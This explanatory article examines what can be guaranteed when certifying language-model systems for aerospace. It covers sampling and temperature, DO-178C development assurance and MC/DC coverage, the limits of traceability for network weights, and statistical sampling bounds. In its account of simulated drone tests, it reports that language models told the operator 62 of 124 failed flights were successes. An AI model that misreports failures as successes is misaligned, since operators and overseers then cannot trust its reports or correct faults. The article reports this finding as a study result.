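# Safety certification for systems built on language models in aerospace: what can be guaranteed and what cannot

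## Language models in aircraft and what certification means

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text or commands one small piece at a time, usually by drawing each piece at random from probabilities it computes. Aerospace companies and university groups are trying these models as document assistants, crew advisers, mission planners and drone operators. Certification is an aviation authority's finding that a product, such as an aeroplane or an engine, meets its safety requirements. It becomes relevant to language models when someone wants to install one where its mistakes could hurt people. Researchers can measure how often a model fails by running it many thousands of times, but aviation authorities approve airborne software mainly on evidence of how engineers specified, built and checked it.

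### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, punctuation marks and groups of digits. Engineers train it by adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts the next token well in a very large body of text. They then train it further to follow instructions. They don't write code for particular requests.

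To answer a prompt, the network takes in the whole text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the developer sets. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. It repeats these steps until it draws a special end marker.

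Temperature controls how often a model picks an unlikely token. Suppose an operator has asked a drone to climb to thirty metres. The model has produced "climb to", and only three tokens could come next, with invented scores of 5, 3 and 0.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 98.2% | 87.6% | 69.0% |
| 40 | 3 | 1.8% | 11.8% | 25.4% |
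| 300 | 0 | 0.004% | 0.6% | 5.7% |

At temperature 1, the tenfold altitude appears about once in 170 runs of the same prompt, and at 0.5 about once in 22,000. The formula never gives it a probability of exactly zero. Developers can restrict the program to drawing from only the few most likely tokens. This removes "300" in this example, but it does not remove a wrong token that the network ranks first.

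Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the token with the highest score, which removes the deliberate randomness but often not all of the variation. A provider's server handles many requests together, so the order of the arithmetic can change with the load, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. Every later token then follows from a different text. More importantly, a repeatable answer can still be wrong. If a certain phrasing leads the network to wrongly score "300" highest, the model fails on that phrasing every time. Engineers would call this a systematic fault, a design error that causes the same failure whenever its triggering conditions occur. A language model's failure rate therefore depends on both the random selection of tokens and the prompts it happens to receive.

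### Proposed roles and how an error reaches the aircraft

How much this matters depends on what stands between the model's output and the aircraft. Document work on the ground has the most steps in between. In May, Airbus (2026) signed an agreement with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. The listed uses include automatically producing technical documents for aircraft and helicopters and supporting engineers during development, test and certification. The agreement also covers exploring AI models on board aircraft and spacecraft. Its example is automatic object recognition, a task more for image-processing models than for text generators. The European Space Agency's (ESA, 2026) joint projects with Mistral already include Orbit, a secure assistant for engineers.

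Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, describe a tool that answers questions about European drone rules. They divided the rules by hand into passages, one for each article or piece of guidance. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the passages that match it best, by meaning and by shared words. The language model then writes an answer, under instructions to use only those passages and to cite them. The tool supports decisions but leaves every conclusion to a person. That person can catch a misquotation by opening the cited passage, but a passage that the search missed is harder to notice because nothing on the screen points to it. Immordino and colleagues note that earlier evaluations traced many incomplete or incorrect answers to such misses. An error can affect an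 aircraft only if it goes uncorrected into an approved design, a manual or an application.

Advice to the crew passes through only one person, perhaps within a few minutes, before it can affect the flight. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports on FOR-DEC AI, a system from the company Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information, compare options and see where they are uncertain. It was one of ten finalists, out of 50 submissions, in a competition that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) held in September 2026. The description could fit a language model or another technique. Kairós says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". According to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*, Airbus sees help for pilots as one of the first applications of its deal with Mistral. In light aviation, Siff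 (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, reports that more than a dozen companies are working on cockpit products that involve AI in some way.

In mission planning, a model drafts a route or a sequence of tasks that other software then carries out. A person may review the plan, but any error the reviewer misses is carried out in flight. Public examples are scarce. A related one appears in *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* (Ryan, 2026), which reports that AI agents from Jeppesen ForeFlight, a supplier of flight-planning software, will at first handle crew scheduling and disruptions. These tasks don't include planning the flight path, and the agents may not be built on language models, since "AI agent" is a wider term.

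A language model can control an aircraft most directly by issuing commands to it. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) built a server that lets a language model call 98 functions, such as taking off or flying to a point. The model writes a function call as text, a surrounding program executes it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model's output marks the mission as finished. An ordinary autopilot on the drone keeps it stable throughout. The server can also accept a whole flight plan in one call and execute it, so the system can serve as a tool for mission planners too.

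Over 1,010 simulated flights, eight of eleven models passed at least 90% of six routine missions on one widely used autopilot, and seven did so on another. Those figures leave out how long the drone hovered in the first mission. When hovering time was also scored, only one model reached 90% on the first autopilot and three on the second. A language model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another function call. Asked to hold position for about ten seconds, models came within two seconds of that in 26 of 110 trials and stopped before eight seconds in 53. The models also reported 62 of 124 failed flights to the operator as successes. Tests on real quadcopters took place inside netted cages, with a safety pilot holding a radio kill switch.

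The tests used six routine missions and a cage, conditions very different from those of an airliner, and Ramos Silva and Burke present their results as observations under test conditions. Still, the work shows that direct command by a language model already functions well enough for somebody to want it approved.

### Who approves a product and who authorises an operation

A system built on a language model needs more than a good flight record to enter service. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) lists traceability, human oversight and a deterministic fallback among the things that must accompany technical performance. An aviation authority makes the decision, and what it assesses depends on the kind of aircraft.

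For most crewed aircraft, the authority approves a product. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate once the applicant has shown that the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller meets the airworthiness rules. EASA does the same for most designs in the European Union, while national authorities issue certificates of airworthiness for the individual aircraft on their registers. The United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority does both. Authorities approve software as part of the aircraft, engine or equipment that contains it, and do not give it a separate type certificate. A change to approved software is therefore a change to the design and also needs approval. This process is a poor fit for companies that sell language models over the internet and replace them every few months. A document assistant used on the ground mostly falls outside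 the process, because it is not part of any aircraft and engineers are responsible for what they take from it.

Authorising an operation is a separate decision about who may fly what, where, and under which procedures. An airline needs aeroplanes of a certified type and an operator's certificate, while many drones need only the operational approval. In the EU, if a drone's flights carry more than minimal risk, its operator typically submits a risk assessment to the national authority. The assessment often uses a method called SORA, which assigns the operation one of six levels of required assurance. The authority can then accept a drone with no type certificate because it will stay over an empty field, though it might reject the same drone with the same language model over a town.

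### Failure conditions and development assurance levels

The rules for large aeroplanes start from what could happen to the people on board. A failure condition is an effect that one or more failures or errors cause, or help cause, on the aircraft, its occupants and the crew's ability to cope. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on section 25.1309, a US rule for transport aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions into five classes and gives an average probability per flight hour for four of them. The last column of the table gives the development assurance level (DAL) that normally follows from each class under ARP4754, an industry guideline the FAA accepts.

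| Class | Effect | Allowed probability | Order of magnitude per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1e-3 or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote | 1e-5 or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 1e-7 or less | B |
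| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 1e-9 or less | A |

The notation 1e-9 means one in a billion. EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes use the same limit for catastrophic conditions, according to a summary by the training firm Sassofia (2024). The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure comes from an overall objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million flight hours. If a typical large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, dividing that rate equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

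The 1e-9 limit is an average over the fleet. The FAA divides the predicted number of occurrences over the operating life of all aeroplanes of a type by their total flight hours. A thousand aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years accumulate 90 million hours. At a rate of 1e-9 per hour, the expected number of occurrences is 0.09, so the event will very likely never happen to any of them. The FAA can accept a calculated value up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 1e-9. Under a separate requirement, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is.

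Probabilities suit parts that wear out or break much better than they suit mistakes in development. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer works as intended, while an error can be a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Engineers can find such mistakes in a simple device by testing everything it can do, but a complex system has too many states for that. The applicant may then use development assurance, which is planned and documented work that gives confidence that errors in requirements, design and code have been found and corrected. The worse the possible effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be. The development assurance level (DAL) sets the required rigour, and DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, lists the objectives for each level.

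To set the assurance level, engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one were lost or went wrong without anyone noticing. They classify each outcome by severity, and the worst one sets the starting level. For example, a system might send altitude commands to an autopilot. If it stops sending them, the aircraft holds its height and the crew take over, which may be a minor condition. If it sends a plausible but wrong altitude near a mountain, the result may be catastrophic, so the function starts at level A. ARP4754 lets the applicant assign lower levels to some components when independent functions would all have to go wrong together to cause the outcome. The level describes how much assurance work the developers did rather than a failure rate, so level A alone does not show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

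The safety of a system that only advises the crew depends largely on whether the pilots would catch a bad suggestion. The applicant can count on them to do so only after verifying that they will recognise the problem and can reasonably be expected to act in time. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify crew error. A warning flag can alert the crew to a failed instrument, but a language model's wrong answer may be as fluent as its right ones. The applicant would therefore have to support the claim that "the pilot decides" with evidence from pilots in realistic conditions.

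### Three kinds of guarantee

A drone controlled by a language model might have a safety requirement that it must never receive a commanded altitude above 120 metres. A claim that the system meets this requirement could mean any of three things.

A mathematical proof would show that, for every prompt in a defined set, the commanded altitude is at most 120 metres. This claim does not depend on how often each prompt occurs, so a single counterexample in the set refutes it. It does not cover prompts outside the set. Softmax gives every token some probability at any temperature above zero, so a model that samples at random could still command 300 metres. A proof about such a model can succeed only if something removes the forbidden tokens before sampling or blocks the forbidden command afterward.

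A statistical bound allows for rare failures and sets an upper limit on their rate: "With 95% confidence, at most one command in a thousand exceeds 120 metres when the prompts come from this distribution." The confidence figure describes the test procedure. If the true rate were higher than one in a thousand, the test would wrongly pass the system at most 5% of the time. The bound applies only to the probability distribution from which the testers drew their prompts. If operators in service phrase their requests differently, or someone plants hostile text in the model's input, the bound does not cover the new failure rate. A bound of this kind that comes from samples of a model's output is called a sampling certificate.

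Evidence about the development process would support a different kind of statement, such as "Engineers wrote the 120-metre limit down as a requirement, traced it to the code that enforces it, tested that code against it, and had independent colleagues check the work." This statement includes no frequency and no claim about every possible input. It is valuable because long experience shows that people who work this way find most of their mistakes, and because the authority can inspect the records. Developers can produce this evidence fairly easily for a few lines of code that compare a number with 120, but for the language model itself they would first have to identify which of its billions of weights implement the limit.

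## Why aviation software is approved on its development and not on a measured failure rate

In the rules for large aeroplanes, the limit of one failure in a billion hours applies to a failure condition, such as a false altitude reading that misleads the crew near the ground. The programs that contribute to the condition have no failure probability of their own. People who compare artificial intelligence with aviation often treat the limit as a standard that each piece of flight software has to meet. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), for example, proposes certifying neural networks from sampled failures and applies 1e-9 per hour directly to a network that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake.

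Suppose two identical computers supply the altitude, and the crew is misled only if both go wrong in the same hour. Each computer's hardware fails this way once in 100,000 hours. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1e-5 × 1e-5 = 1e-10, which is within the limit. But both computers run the same program. If it contains an error that appears whenever the aircraft crosses the 180th meridian, both go wrong at the same moment. The failures are then not independent, so multiplying the two rates no longer gives the chance that both fail. Safety engineers assign the program a development assurance level rather than a failure rate, and its developers have to show that they did the work required for that level.

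Under DO-178C, developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*).

### Why a program has no fixed failure rate

Bearings and relays wear out, and no two are quite alike, so testing a few hundred gives a good idea of how the rest will behave. Software does not corrode or fatigue, as Daniels and Tudor point out, and every copy is the same, with errors that are systematic faults present from the first day.

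Engineers can still count how often a program fails. If F is the set of inputs on which it fails, and r(x) is how often input x arrives per hour, then

failure rate = Σ r(x), summed over every x in F

The developers fix F when they write the program, but r depends on the routes, the weather and the crew. The same program can therefore have a failure rate of zero in one operation and a high one in another. For example, the engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused a software component from Ariane 4. The new rocket's horizontal velocity grew too large for the variable that stored it, and the rocket was lost.

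Specialists in software reliability think statistics can still be applied to software failures. Daniels and Tudor quote two of them, Ladkin and Littlewood, who accept that a program fails in the same way whenever the circumstances repeat exactly, but treat failures as a random process because nobody knows when a fatal input will arrive. Daniels and Tudor reply that the usual models assume the same chance of success on every run, which is often false. A program that counts its runs in a 16-bit variable can work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and fail on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor concede that the assumption may hold for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between runs.

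Either side of this dispute can be right about a language model, depending on how the model is used. If each test starts with an empty history and an independently drawn prompt, the chance of failure is the same every time, and the random choice of tokens adds further randomness. However, the drone controllers that Ramos Silva and Burke tested accumulate a history of function calls and results, so the tenth call can fail because of something that happened at the third.

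The committees that wrote the standard also considered predicting software reliability. *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* (Holloway, 2015), a message to a system safety mailing list, compares the wording of two editions. The committee for DO-178B (1992) hoped to set numerical requirements for the probability of remaining errors but found no method good enough. That edition still allowed applicants to propose a reliability model if the authority agreed. DO-178C (2011) omits this option and states that "currently available methods do not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Holloway, who works at NASA, thinks one could reasonably conclude that acceptance of such models had fallen.

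The passage in DO-178C rules out methods that predict reliability from development data, such as the structure of the code or the rate at which reviewers find defects. It doesn't rule out sampling the outputs of a finished program. The FAA's 1988 guidance, since replaced, gave a broader reason: it is "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that remain after development and testing.

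### What DO-178C requires

AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, a short guide from a company that sells programming tools, describes the standard as a set of objectives, activities that achieve them, and documents that serve as evidence. The developers first agree on a plan with the authority. They then write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. Here is a simplified, invented example: "The software shall extend the ground spoilers if the left and right main landing gear are both compressed, or if the wheels are spinning." Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift after touchdown, so that the aeroplane's weight rests on its wheels and the brakes can grip.

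The developers derive low-level requirements from the high-level requirements, with enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. If a low-level requirement comes from a design choice and not from a high-level requirement, the developers must send it back to the safety engineers, who check whether it creates a new hazard.

Traceability links all these layers in both directions. Engineers can follow the links down from the requirements to find any that nobody implemented, and up from the code to find code that no requirement calls for. The links also connect each requirement to its tests and their results.

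The testers write their tests from the requirements, not the code, because a test based on the code would repeat any misunderstanding the programmer had. They include abnormal inputs, such as an impossible value from a gear sensor. Then they measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercised. If the tests didn't exercise a line, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line has no purpose. The developers have to find out which, and writing a new test only to reach the line doesn't tell them.

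For some objectives DO-178C also requires independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking. The demands grow with the level:

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
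| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

Level A adds only two objectives to those of level B: coverage of individual conditions, and a check on any machine code that the compiler added without a counterpart in the source.

### Testing "(A and B) or C"

The coverage that level A requires is called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a true-or-false expression that the program evaluates, and its conditions are the simple statements inside it. The spoiler requirement is the decision "(A and B) or C", where A means that the left gear is compressed, B that the right gear is compressed, and C that the wheels are spinning. MC/DC requires tests in which the decision and each condition take both values, and in which each condition on its own changes the result. Four tests are enough:

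| Test | A: left gear | B: right gear | C: wheels spinning | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Extend |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Do not extend |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Do not extend |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Extend |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests of this kind, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

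The weaker measures miss errors that MC/DC catches. Suppose the programmer forgot "or C". Tests 1 and 2 make the decision true once and false once, which satisfies the decision coverage required at level B. The faulty program passes both tests but fails test 4.

However, full MC/DC does not show that the code is correct. Suppose the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "A and (B or C)". This program passes all four tests, and the tests still achieve full MC/DC on it. But when only the right gear is compressed and the wheels are spinning, the program leaves the spoilers in when it is required to extend them. Using that case as test 4 would have caught the error with the same coverage score. Reviewers have to find the errors that tests miss by comparing the code with the requirement.

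### Why traceability and coverage fail for network weights

The program that runs a language model is short. It mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, and almost none of its branches depend on what the prompt means. A single prompt can run nearly every line, so full statement coverage after one test shows only that the arithmetic code ran.

Testers could instead count how many of the network's internal units their prompts activate. However, they couldn't trace an inactive unit to a requirement, as they can with an unexecuted branch in ordinary code, because nobody wrote down a purpose for the unit.

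Traceability fails for related reasons. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) discusses networks that recognise runways in camera images. Different parameters matter for different inputs, so nobody can follow the effect of a single parameter on the output. The parameter values come from training examples, so engineers would have to trace them through the data to reach a requirement. The intermediate layers build representations that engineers can't match to requirements either.

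A language model's training data are mostly ordinary text written for purposes unrelated to aircraft, so requirements are hard to trace down to the data. Tracing the model's functions back up to requirements is equally hard. A model that plans drone flights can probably also translate recipes and write poetry, though no requirement for the drone calls for either. Developers of ordinary avionics would have to remove or disable such extra functions, but in a neural network the same weights may serve both these and the required functions.

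An applicant who separated the program from the weights would still have to show that the weights are right. DO-178C allows developers to treat a file of settings as data with its own verification. The team could trace the multiplication routine to a requirement to multiply and verify the routine to level A. But the requirement that matters, "command the altitude the operator asked for", would trace to one file of several billion numbers.

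### Formal methods and tool qualification

Two companion documents from 2011 widen the choice of evidence. DO-333 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check programs. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues explain in *Testing or Formal Verification* that DO-178C lets such proofs replace certain forms of testing. The developers must state the property they want to prove in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, show that the method never "proves" anything false, and justify their assumptions. Trying to prove the spoiler logic correct would cover all eight combinations and reveal the misplaced bracket at once. The requirement that a command match what the operator meant is much harder to write in such a notation.

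DO-330 covers tool qualification. A tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires, and nobody verifies its output in the required way. A program that measures test coverage usually needs qualification, but a compiler usually doesn't because the developers test the compiled program anyway.

A language model that drafts code doesn't need qualification as long as engineers review, trace and test the draft as they would a colleague's. This is the easiest way for language models to contribute to certified software, and none of their weights end up in the aircraft. To skip the review, a company would have to qualify the model as a tool and face the problem of showing that it meets its requirements.

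### Whether the process delivers one in a billion

Nobody has shown that software developed to level A contributes to a catastrophic condition less than once in a billion hours. More generally, the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) reported hard-to-find evidence that certification schemes work. It cited a comparison by German and Mooney, who found no discernible difference between software certified to levels A and B in the anomalies that remained, many of which were serious and related to safety. It also cited a survey in which 59% of respondents said that MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors, and 12% said that it never did. The permitted probability is a hundred times lower for a catastrophic condition than for a hazardous one, but no published measurement shows that the two objectives level A adds to level B achieve that reduction.

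Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no public data on the defect rate at any level and proposed an experiment to collect some. One team would verify an existing open-source program to level D. Another would verify it to level C and then do the extra work for levels B and A. The experiment would compare the number of defects found with the effort spent. The standard also does not state why its objectives are enough, so NASA researchers had to reconstruct the argument in the Explicate '78 project, whose report the FAA hosts.

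Defenders of the standard rely on its record. Daniels and Tudor wrote in 2022 that, in almost thirty years, nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to a failure of DO-178B software to implement its requirements. Airliners flew very roughly a billion hours in that time. With no such losses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about three per billion hours. This bound applies to all the software on board combined, and it is far below the overall objective of one accident from aircraft systems per ten million hours.

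This is better evidence than the critics suggest, but it is an average over many conventional programs in aircraft that also had backups and pilots. In 2005, a flaw in the software of a Boeing 777's sensor unit caused contradictory speed warnings and an uncommanded climb near Perth. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed safely, so the flaw doesn't appear in a count of lost aircraft.

The record also does not show which part of the process is effective. The National Research Council's committee suggested that the strict procedures may help mainly by sustaining a culture in which developers are cautious and value criticism. If so, a company that copied the paperwork without the culture would benefit less. Daniels worries that someone might save money by dropping an objective that turns out to have mattered.

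### When the requirements are wrong

Aviation software's safety record counts only accidents in which the software "failed to implement its requirements", so it excludes a 1993 accident in which the software met its specification exactly. An Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in strong wind on a wet runway. To prevent reverse thrust in flight, its software allowed reverse thrust only when both main landing gears were compressed. According to the National Academies, the aeroplane aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, and it ran off the runway into an embankment.

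The Boeing 737 MAX is the gravest case of this kind. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, false readings from a single sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people. Daniels and Tudor stress that the code did what its requirements specified.

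The requirements allowed one faulty sensor to trigger the system. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as a major failure condition, assuming that pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. The simulator tests behind that assumption did not reproduce the confusing alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The type had been in service for less than two years and had flown very roughly a million hours. Two losses in that time give a rate about two thousand times the one allowed for a single catastrophic condition. A good average across the industry is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the next design.

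Traceability can't catch this kind of error, because the code traces perfectly to the wrong requirement. Coding errors are a small part of the problem. The National Research Council cited a study of fatal accidents in which coding errors made up only 3% of the failures caused by developers' mistakes.

### The argument for accepting a measured rate

Since the evidence for development assurance is thin, and networks can't supply most of it anyway, some engineers want authorities to accept measured performance. The argument runs as follows:

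1. Passengers need harmful failures to be rare. How the developers achieved this matters only as a sign that they did.
2. Development evidence is an indirect sign, and nobody has measured how reliable it is.
3. A neural network can't even provide this sign in the usual form, because traceability and coverage mean little for its weights.
4. Testers can observe failures directly by running the network in situations drawn from its intended use, without knowing how it works inside.
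5. Authorities already trust decision-makers whose inner workings nobody can inspect, namely pilots.
6. An authority should therefore approve a network whose measured failure rate is below the limit for the failure condition it could cause.

Durand and colleagues defend a cautious version of this approach. They compare it to hardware qualification, where engineers test a part without reconstructing how its maker designed it. They still want developers to keep the weights and test data under strict version control, and they restrict the argument to networks that always give the same output for the same input. Their example is a runway detector with a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches, with conventional software bounding and monitoring the detector's output. They note that EASA regards an estimated failure probability as necessary but not sufficient.

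An applicant may make such a case, since the FAA presents its guidance as one acceptable means of compliance, not the only one. The applicant would then need a safety case, an argument written for one particular system. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, thinks a safety case can give stronger assurance at lower cost because it fits the system exactly. But a single safety case may have very little of the industry-wide experience that supports a standard. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless.

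The first premise omits the separate rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. The FAA lets applicants disregard a single failure only if any experienced person would agree that it won't happen, and they can't use probabilistic methods to make that judgment. In its 1988 guidance, the FAA wrote that a record without failures "may be extensive, but it can never be enough". So even a perfect measurement of a 1e-9 failure rate would not let a language model control a function whose failure alone could destroy an airliner. Supporters can answer that an independent check should screen the model's output, which would also reduce the reliability the model needs.

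Very low failure rates are also hard to measure. In *Aircraft Software Certification*, Rushby puts the practical limit of random testing at about one failure in 10,000 demands. That would be enough for roles in which an error has only minor effects, but the FAA doesn't require a numerical analysis for minor failure conditions. Where the rules for large aeroplanes do require a number, the rate is mostly too low to measure by testing.

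Daniels and Tudor add that the result holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware and in the same pattern of use. If the developers find a failure and fix it, they have a new program and must restart the test. Retesting is less of a burden for a language model, because a computer can repeat a million simulated runs overnight, while a million flight hours would take years.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as a failure. Someone has to write the rule that a judge, whether a program or a person, uses to mark each output as good or bad. If Boeing had sampled the outputs of MCAS and checked them against the system's requirements, every nose-down command would have counted as a success. A judge that checked whether the aircraft survived could have found the fault, but only if the testers had simulated failed sensors and realistic pilot behavior. Measured failure rates and development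 evidence both have this weakness, so replacing one with the other does not remove it.

### The comparison with pilots

The fifth premise is probably the most persuasive to people outside aviation. Examiners assess pilots without inspecting how their brains would handle an engine fire. Candidates pass written exams and flight tests, gain experience, and return for regular checks. An airline captain in the United States or Europe normally needs at least 1,500 flight hours.

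An accident-free record of 1,500 hours is weak evidence of a low accident rate, though. A pilot who caused an average of one accident every 500 hours would still have a 5% chance of causing none in that time, so the record can't show with 95% confidence that the pilot's rate is lower than one in 500 hours. Authorities license pilots because they know from generations of earlier pilots what passing the tests predicts. They have no such history for language models. A model may also pass a written exam because similar questions appeared in its training text.

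Pilots also make different mistakes from one another, so one of the two pilots normally on an airliner can often catch what the other misses. Copies of the same model, however, have the same weights, so an unusual phrasing that causes an error in one copy will probably cause it in every copy across the fleet.

The comparison with human pilots also favors the model in some ways. Testers can put a model through 100,000 simulated engine fires, while no human candidate could sit through even 1,000. The model doesn't get tired, and the copy that flies is identical to the one that passed the test. If its errors turned out to be stable and well understood, an authority might eventually know more about the model than about any individual pilot.

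Pilots are a poor precedent for giving a language model sole control. The FAA doesn't quantify crew error, so it doesn't approve aircraft based on a measured pilot failure rate. It requires designers to allow for the mistakes crews can reasonably be expected to make after a failure. A language model approved on the same terms would also need an aircraft designed to tolerate its mistakes.

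## How sampling bounds a language model's failure rate

The number of mistakes the aircraft would have to tolerate depends on how often the model makes them. Testers can run the model many times, count its failures and work out how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. The result is a sampling certificate. Computer scientists call this "certifying" the model, although no authority takes part. Nobody can calculate the failure rate from a large model's weights, but sampling needs only the model's outputs, so it works even when the developer keeps the weights secret.

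### What goes into a sampling certificate

Suppose a company wants to know how reliably a language model turns an operator's typed instruction into a drone command. The company first writes a specification that defines success as a command containing the manoeuvre and altitude the operator asked for.

The company then fixes the input distribution. It can't collect its operators' future instructions, so it writes a program that generates instructions. The program picks a manoeuvre, an altitude and a phrasing at random, and adds a spelling mistake to a set share of the instructions. The certificate covers only instructions from this program, and the failure rate may be higher on others. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), five models answered only when their stated confidence passed a threshold. The researchers had set the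 threshold on school science questions to keep errors below 20%. On questions about popular misconceptions, four of the five models had error rates above 30%.

The test runs also have to be independent, and every run has to follow the same probabilities. Runs are not independent if a server reuses stored answers, and they may no longer follow the same probabilities if the provider updates the model during the test. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a programming language for such tests, therefore requires every outside tool to start afresh in each run and to behave the same way throughout. If the model flies whole missions, each mission has to count as one run, because an early function call can cause a later one to fail. A thousand missions of ten calls each therefore give 1,000 samples, not 10,000.

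Finally, a judge marks each output as a success or a failure. Here the judge can be a short program that compares the command with the manoeuvre and altitude used to write the instruction. For advice to a crew, the judge would more likely be a person or another language model, whose mistakes would distort the failure count.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

If the model fails x times in n runs, x/n is the natural estimate of its failure probability p. It makes a poor guarantee, because a bad model can get lucky. In 1934 the statisticians Clopper and Pearson worked out which values of p are reasonably compatible with a given count. Their interval runs from a lower limit L to an upper limit U, which solve these equations:

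Σ C(n, k) · L^k · (1 − L)^(n − k) = α/2, summed over k from x to n

Σ C(n, k) · U^k · (1 − U)^(n − k) = α/2, summed over k from 0 to x

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs fail. The confidence level is 1 − α, so α is 0.05 at 95% confidence. The second sum is the probability of seeing x failures or fewer if the true failure probability is U. If the true probability were higher than U, a count that low would be even less likely. At 95% confidence, at least 95% of repeated tests would produce an interval that contains p, whatever its true value.

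A safety argument usually needs only the upper limit, so testers can use all of α in the second equation. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this one-sided form to bound how many attacks a filter misses. Software can compute the limit directly as a quantile of the beta distribution: U = Beta⁻¹(1 − α; x + 1, n − x).

With no failures, only the first term of the sum remains, so (1 − U)^n = α. At 95% confidence,

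U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Small tests give weak bounds even when they find no failures. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), for example, a small model made no errors of one type in 41 cases, but the upper bound on its rate of that error was still 7%.

If the drone company tests 10,000 instructions, it might see no failures, or it might see four:

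| Failures in 10,000 | Observed rate | One-sided 95% upper bound | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.030%, about 1 in 3,300 | 0% to 0.037% |
| 4 | 0.040% | 0.092%, about 1 in 1,100 | 0.011% to 0.102% |

A model that fails once in 3,300 instructions would have a 5% chance of completing all 10,000 runs without a failure, which is why the bound can't be lower. A test that allowed four failures would need about 30,500 runs to support the same bound. The company has to choose the number of runs in advance. If it keeps testing until the bound looks good enough, a bad model gets many chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

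Trying many versions of a system causes a similar problem. Suppose the company tests 20 system prompts (the standing instructions that the model receives before each request), and every version fails at exactly the highest rate allowed. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To correct for this, the company can choose the best version on one set of samples and test it on another. It can also divide α by the number of versions, which in this example doubles the zero-failure bound to 0.06%. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) divides α across its candidate thresholds. However, its reported certificate uses the same data to set the candidates and to compute the bounds. The exact guarantee applies only to a variant that uses separate data for each step.

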